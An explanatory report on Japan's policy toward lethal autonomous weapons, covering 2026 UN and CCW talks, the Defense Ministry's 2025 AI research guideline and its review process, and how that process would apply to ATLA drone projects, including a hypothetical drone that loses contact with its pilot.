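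The lack of agreed definitions was once a stronger objection. Onodera mentioned it in the Diet in 2018, but by 2024 Japan was telling the UN that states could make progress without a definition of LAWS. Since September 2026, states have at least had an agreed description.

Japan suggested codes of conduct, guidelines, shared good practice and political declarations instead of a treaty. It wrote in the 2024 paper that the outcome needed "not legal bindingness, but rather effective rules", and it argued that rules work only if the major powers join in. The UN committee vote of October 2026 illustrates how hard it is to get them to join. The United States, Russia and North Korea were among the five states that opposed the call for negotiations, and China abstained.

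But Japan has set aside its preference for major-power participation before, when it joined the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions although the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both. In a September speech, *Statement delivered by Ambassador ICHIKAWA Tomiko*, Ichikawa (2026) promised to keep promoting those treaties and also called for rules on LAWS that all the major players could accept.

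### The case for binding rules

Campaigners want a treaty because voluntary principles let each government decide what counts as enough human control and change its mind later. According to 日本時事新聞, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. It says the experts could not agree on any such prohibitions and only reaffirmed general principles of the law. The ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but did not reach the final text.

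The ICRC's proposals would restrict Japan more than the pledge does. If a commander set the same limits on area and time for a drone that hunted soldiers, a human would be involved, so the pledge would probably allow Japan to develop it. The ICRC would ban the drone because it targets people. The proposals and the pledge are closer on predictability, since Japan treats it as necessary for human judgment.

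Campaigners also argue that the matter is urgent. Løvold reports that Nicole van Rooijen, who heads the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, said after the November conference that armies were already deploying autonomous weapons technology and that delay put civilians at risk. Soka Gakkai International, the worldwide association of the Buddhist movement that founded the Japanese political party Komeito, also called for early regulation in July 2026. World Tribune published its statement in *SGI calls for early regulation of autonomous weapons* (2026).

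### Japan and the November 2026 conference

Two months before the CCW's review conference, Ambassador Ichikawa asked for norms "that are both universal and effective" and for further talks within the CCW on rules that states could reach consensus on. Ichikawa did not repeat Japan's 2024 remark about legally binding rules or endorse a binding protocol.

The conference's decision largely matches those requests. It keeps the expert group working by consensus on an instrument whose legal status is undecided. The group's previous mandate was only to draft elements for such an instrument. 日本時事新聞 reports that the group will meet for ten days a year, as the United States had proposed. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states had wanted 25 days in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year's talks. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) called the result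 a watered-down agreement.

The conference also endorsed the elements the experts agreed in September, several of which resemble Japan's 2024 proposals. States should operate LAWS under responsible human command and cannot transfer responsibility to a machine. They should limit the targets, duration, area and scale of use and, where feasible, be able to stop or disable the weapons.

日本時事新聞 confirmed that Japan attended the week's meeting but could not establish from published documents what position its delegation took, so it is unclear whether Japan joined the majority that had backed negotiations on a binding protocol. The newspaper called on the government to tell the public, before the experts meet again on 1 March 2027, whether it still holds its 2024 position, what kind of rules it wants, and which countries it wants to bring into them.

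## How the pledge reaches ATLA's research

The Ministry of Defense connected the pledge to its research programme in July 2024, in its basic policy on the use of AI. The passage on developing equipment cites the pledge and Japan's endorsement in November 2023 of a US-led political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. The ministry undertook to write a guideline for applying these commitments in research and development. It wanted AI that was reliable and robust and that people could control.

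In the same policy, the ministry listed unmanned systems among seven priority fields for AI. It proposed using AI to steer these systems and decide their actions, so that they could operate more autonomously. The guideline therefore had to let ATLA build more autonomous machines while excluding those the pledge rules out.

### What the 2025 Guideline covers

The ministry published the *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (the 2025 Guideline) on 6 June 2025. Defence Minister Nakatani told reporters that it was meant to manage risk across the ministry's research programmes and to give companies a clearer idea of what to expect if they joined one. He expected this predictability to promote the use of AI in equipment, so the ministry meant the Guideline to encourage military AI as well as to restrain it.

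The Guideline covers projects from the concept stage to the end of research and development, mainly those that build prototypes. It does not cover equipment the ministry buys ready-made or how the Self-Defense Forces use equipment in operations. For example, the ministry's budget request for fiscal 2027 included 36.3 billion yen, plus amounts to be settled later, to buy three types of small attack drone that circle in the air and then destroy people or vehicles. The request does not specify how autonomous the drones are, but the Guideline would not require a review either way. The ministry states in the Guideline that it will not introduce equipment whose use would be illegal, but the Guideline contains no procedure for checking purchases.

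The Guideline uses "AI" to mean machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data. It would therefore not cover a weapon that found and attacked targets unaided using only rules written by engineers. The pledge would still apply to that weapon because it does not depend on how the software works.

The ministry describes the document as a guideline (*shishin*) that "implementers should comply with". It is administrative guidance rather than a statute, with no penalties and no procedure for outsiders to challenge a decision. The ministry calls it a "living document" and allows officials to adapt it to each project.

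### Sorting projects and reviewing the concept

Officials first sort a project by what its AI can affect. If the AI's output does not influence any function with destructive capability, the project is low-risk. An AI that only predicts when a vehicle will need repairs would qualify. The office running a low-risk project assesses the risks itself, usually at routine progress meetings, and needs no outside approval.

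Every other project goes to a legal and policy review before it starts. Reviewers examine what the equipment will do and how the forces expect to use it. On the legal side, they ask whether the concept:

- includes measures to prevent unnecessary suffering
- allows the forces to distinguish military targets from civilians and attack only the former
- includes measures to prevent attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm for the military advantage expected
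- allows precautions at every stage from choosing a target to attacking it
- can comply with other international law and with Japanese law.

The policy side of the Guideline contains the pledge, in almost the same words in Japanese. It requires that a project be "not an autonomous weapon with lethal force that operates completely without human involvement".

Reviewers apply this requirement by asking whether the project would develop such a weapon, and whether its concept allows "an appropriate level of human judgment" and operation within a responsible human chain of command. The second question repeats the stricter passage of Japan's 2024 paper and makes the test harder to pass than the pledge's wording alone would. The ministry does not define "appropriate" here either, so the reviewers must decide what counts.

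If a project fails the legal and policy review, the ministry cancels it at that point. A project that passes is classed as "high-risk" and goes on to technical review.

The decision belongs to an internal ministry body that makes overall decisions on equipment with AI, and its reviewers must include legal experts and the offices responsible. The ministry left the detailed procedures and membership to separate rules. *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025), the ministry's illustrated summary, shows private-sector experts only in the technical review.

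### Checking the prototype

The technical review tests whether a prototype can keep to the approved concept once the forces deploy it. A panel of the ministry's AI specialists questions the project office and consults outside experts when necessary. It meets at several milestones, including before the project starts and before design approval, testing and operational use.

The panel considers seven subjects: human responsibility, operators' understanding, fairness, transparency, reliability, safety and compliance with the law. On human responsibility, it asks whether operators can intervene at the right time and to the right degree, and whether the designers have clearly divided the work between operator and machine. On transparency, it asks whether the developers have recorded their data and algorithms so that somebody can check them later. On reliability, it asks about varied tests and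 about data that resemble real operations.

An appendix suggests tools from the US Department of Defense. One is a nine-question survey of how much people trust a system. Another detects inputs unlike the AI's training data, such as an unfamiliar type of aircraft, so that operators know when the AI's answers may be unreliable.

The Guideline does not require a project to be cancelled automatically if its prototype fails the technical review. The project office could presumably correct the fault and try again. Once testing has reduced the risks to a level that military units can manage, those units take over responsibility for the remaining risks. The Guideline does not require another review if a unit later gives the weapon wider authority to attack.

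### The research it applies to

According to the ministry's summary, research on AI for unmanned aircraft runs from fiscal 2022 to 2027, the combat support unmanned surface vessel project from 2024 to 2030, and the unmanned ground vehicle system project from 2025 to 2027. Japan's fiscal year begins in April, so the aircraft and vessel projects began before the ministry published the Guideline in June 2025 and could not have had the new review first. For projects already under way, the ministry promised only to decide case by case, taking account of the Guideline's intent and the progress of the work.

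The ground vehicles show that one project can include very different risks. In the ministry's diagram, they gather information, keep watch, carry supplies and casualties, and destroy enemy unmanned ground vehicles. AI that only drives a supply vehicle would be low-risk, but AI that helps destroy an enemy vehicle would need a legal and policy review. The requirement on lethal weapons might still not apply, because the target has no crew.

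ATLA's aviation laboratory is working on what it calls combat support AI. In a November 2025 presentation, it set the goal of an AI that makes air combat decisions at least as well as a pilot. The AI learns by reinforcement learning, repeatedly trying actions in a simulator and favouring those that lead to good results. The laboratory divides the work among several AIs so that people can follow it more easily. One sets the plan for the whole team, others choose each aircraft's movements, and another operates the radar and fires the weapons. The laboratory has also run public contests to collect ideas for air combat AI. The fourth had attracted about 1,700 participants by early November 2025.

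The laboratory also plans a safety switch, a separate system that would monitor the drone in flight. If the AI endangered the drone, the system would disconnect the AI and hand control to simpler software that engineers had already shown to be reliable. This would stop the drone from flying into the ground, for example, but not from attacking the wrong target, because the monitor checks only flight safety.

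### A drone that loses contact

In August 2026 ATLA invited proposals for AI for drones that will fly with Japan's next fighter. The agency gave a reference price of 602 million yen and wants results by March 2029 for use in designing the drones. The AI must understand its surroundings, decide and act when it stops receiving instructions, and explain its decisions in ordinary language.

ATLA cited the Guideline's requirement for appropriate human judgment and a responsible chain of command as a premise of the work. It acknowledged that people cannot always be involved in practice, because a decision may take too long or may not reach the drone. It proposed a drone that can respond appropriately before the human decision, but did not specify whether the response could include firing a weapon. If the drone only moves into position while it waits for permission, a person still decides whether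 to attack, but a drone that fires would need some earlier permission.

It is also unclear how the ministry will arm the drone. The 2027 budget request includes 9.7 billion yen for the project, plus further unpriced items. In it, the ministry describes deception and electronic warfare functions for the drone but does not mention missiles. But in August, bidders had to show that they could develop software that assesses situations and chooses actions by itself in air combat with medium-range missiles.

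In this hypothetical example, which is not an ATLA ruling, the drone carries missiles and accompanies a fighter over the sea. Jamming cuts the drone's link to the pilot, and its radar then detects approaching aircraft.

Officials cannot classify the project as low-risk because the AI can affect when a missile is fired. If the drone carried only decoys and jammers, they might well classify the project as low-risk, and nobody would then have to apply the test for human involvement.

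In the legal part of the review, officials would ask whether the drone could distinguish a bomber from an airliner with its own sensors, since jamming might also have cut off data from other aircraft. They would also ask what the drone does when it is unsure. A concept in which it fires at any aircraft that fails to identify itself would probably fail the review, because that aircraft could be an airliner with a broken transponder.

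Whether the drone meets the requirement for human involvement would depend on what people had authorised before the link failed:

| Authorisation before the link failed | What the drone does next | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot chose a particular bomber and ordered an attack | Follows that bomber and fires | Pass |
| The commander allowed attacks on one type of bomber, in a set area, for 20 minutes | Chooses a bomber of that type and fires | Probably a pass, if reviewers find the limits tight enough |
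| The commander ordered it to protect the fighter but set no limits on targets | Decides what counts as a threat and fires | Probably a fail |
| The commander allowed it to fire only while in contact | Evades, jams or returns to base | Pass |

The drone could use the same software to fly and to recognise aircraft in all four cases. Reviewers therefore cannot judge human involvement from the AI's abilities alone. They also need to know what the forces intend to permit it to do, and whether the design will keep it within those limits.

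The technical panel would have to check the second point. It could ask whether the drone stores the limits securely, stops attacking when the 20 minutes expire, and behaves correctly in tests with jamming. It should also ask whether the commander understands how the drone will apply the limits. An explanation from the drone would help here if it came before take-off and described how the drone would react to different situations. An explanation after the attack would help people investigate a mistake, but it could not retroactively authorise an attack made without permission.

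### How far the Guideline limits research

The ministry is not publicly known to have refused, cancelled or changed any project because of the Guideline. The reviews may still have an effect, since officials may drop doubtful ideas before proposing them and the Guideline does not require the ministry to publish its decisions. But without a known case, outsiders cannot tell how strictly reviewers interpret "appropriate" human judgment.

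The Japan Times identified two weaknesses in the arrangement. Ministry officials screen the ministry's own projects, and the reviews depend on how much companies disclose about AI they regard as intellectual property. Disclosure matters most in the technical review, where the panel needs to know how a company trained and tested its system. The legal and policy review relies more on the ministry's plans for the weapon, so the lack of independence is the greater problem there.

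The August call is the best public evidence that the Guideline influences research. ATLA treated human judgment as a condition of the project and asked for AI that people can question. But it also offered to pay for more autonomy, because a drone that depends on constant instructions is useless when an enemy jams them. The call is for a study, and the Guideline applies mainly to prototypes, so ATLA may acquire much of the decision-making software before anyone reviews an armed drone that uses it.

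The ministry has strong military reasons to want such software. Its March 2026 briefing describes Ukrainian drones that used AI to rank targets and choose where to strike them. The ministry wants Japanese units to be able to use AI on local equipment to keep fighting if their networks fail. It also plans to complete SHIELD, a coastal defence built around unmanned systems, in fiscal 2027. Some of the 100.1 billion yen budgeted for unmanned systems in fiscal 2026 may go to remotely controlled machines, but the forces would have to protect each machine's control link from jamming.

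The ministry's lessons from the Iran war, published in September 2026, add pressure for speed. According to Jiji Press, the ministry concluded that American forces were using AI to select targets and means of attack, and an official warned that cooperation would be difficult if Japan's forces could not keep up. The ministry still called for human involvement, but keeping up with an AI-assisted ally would leave less time for it.

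Staff shortages make it harder to supervise each machine closely. Kyodo News reported in September that a draft defence plan would have Japan buy more than 50,000 unmanned systems, according to Sina's military news service. Many would be in storage at any time, but the ministry would save few staff if each one in use needed its own operator. If one person supervises several drones, control depends more on limits set before the mission.

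The Defense Science and Technology Board, which advises the ministry, wants faster development and continued use of the Guideline. In an April 2026 report that does not represent official policy, the board found that Japan was still studying and prototyping drones to fly alongside fighters, while the United States was already flight-testing them. It recommended that the ministry design equipment within the Guideline and revise the Guideline as the forces gain experience.

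The ministry describes the rule on human involvement as Japan's "current policy stance" and will consider changing it if international discussions produce new ideas that Japan thinks it should adopt. The ministry could then define how much human judgment a drone needs when it loses contact, or relax the requirement.
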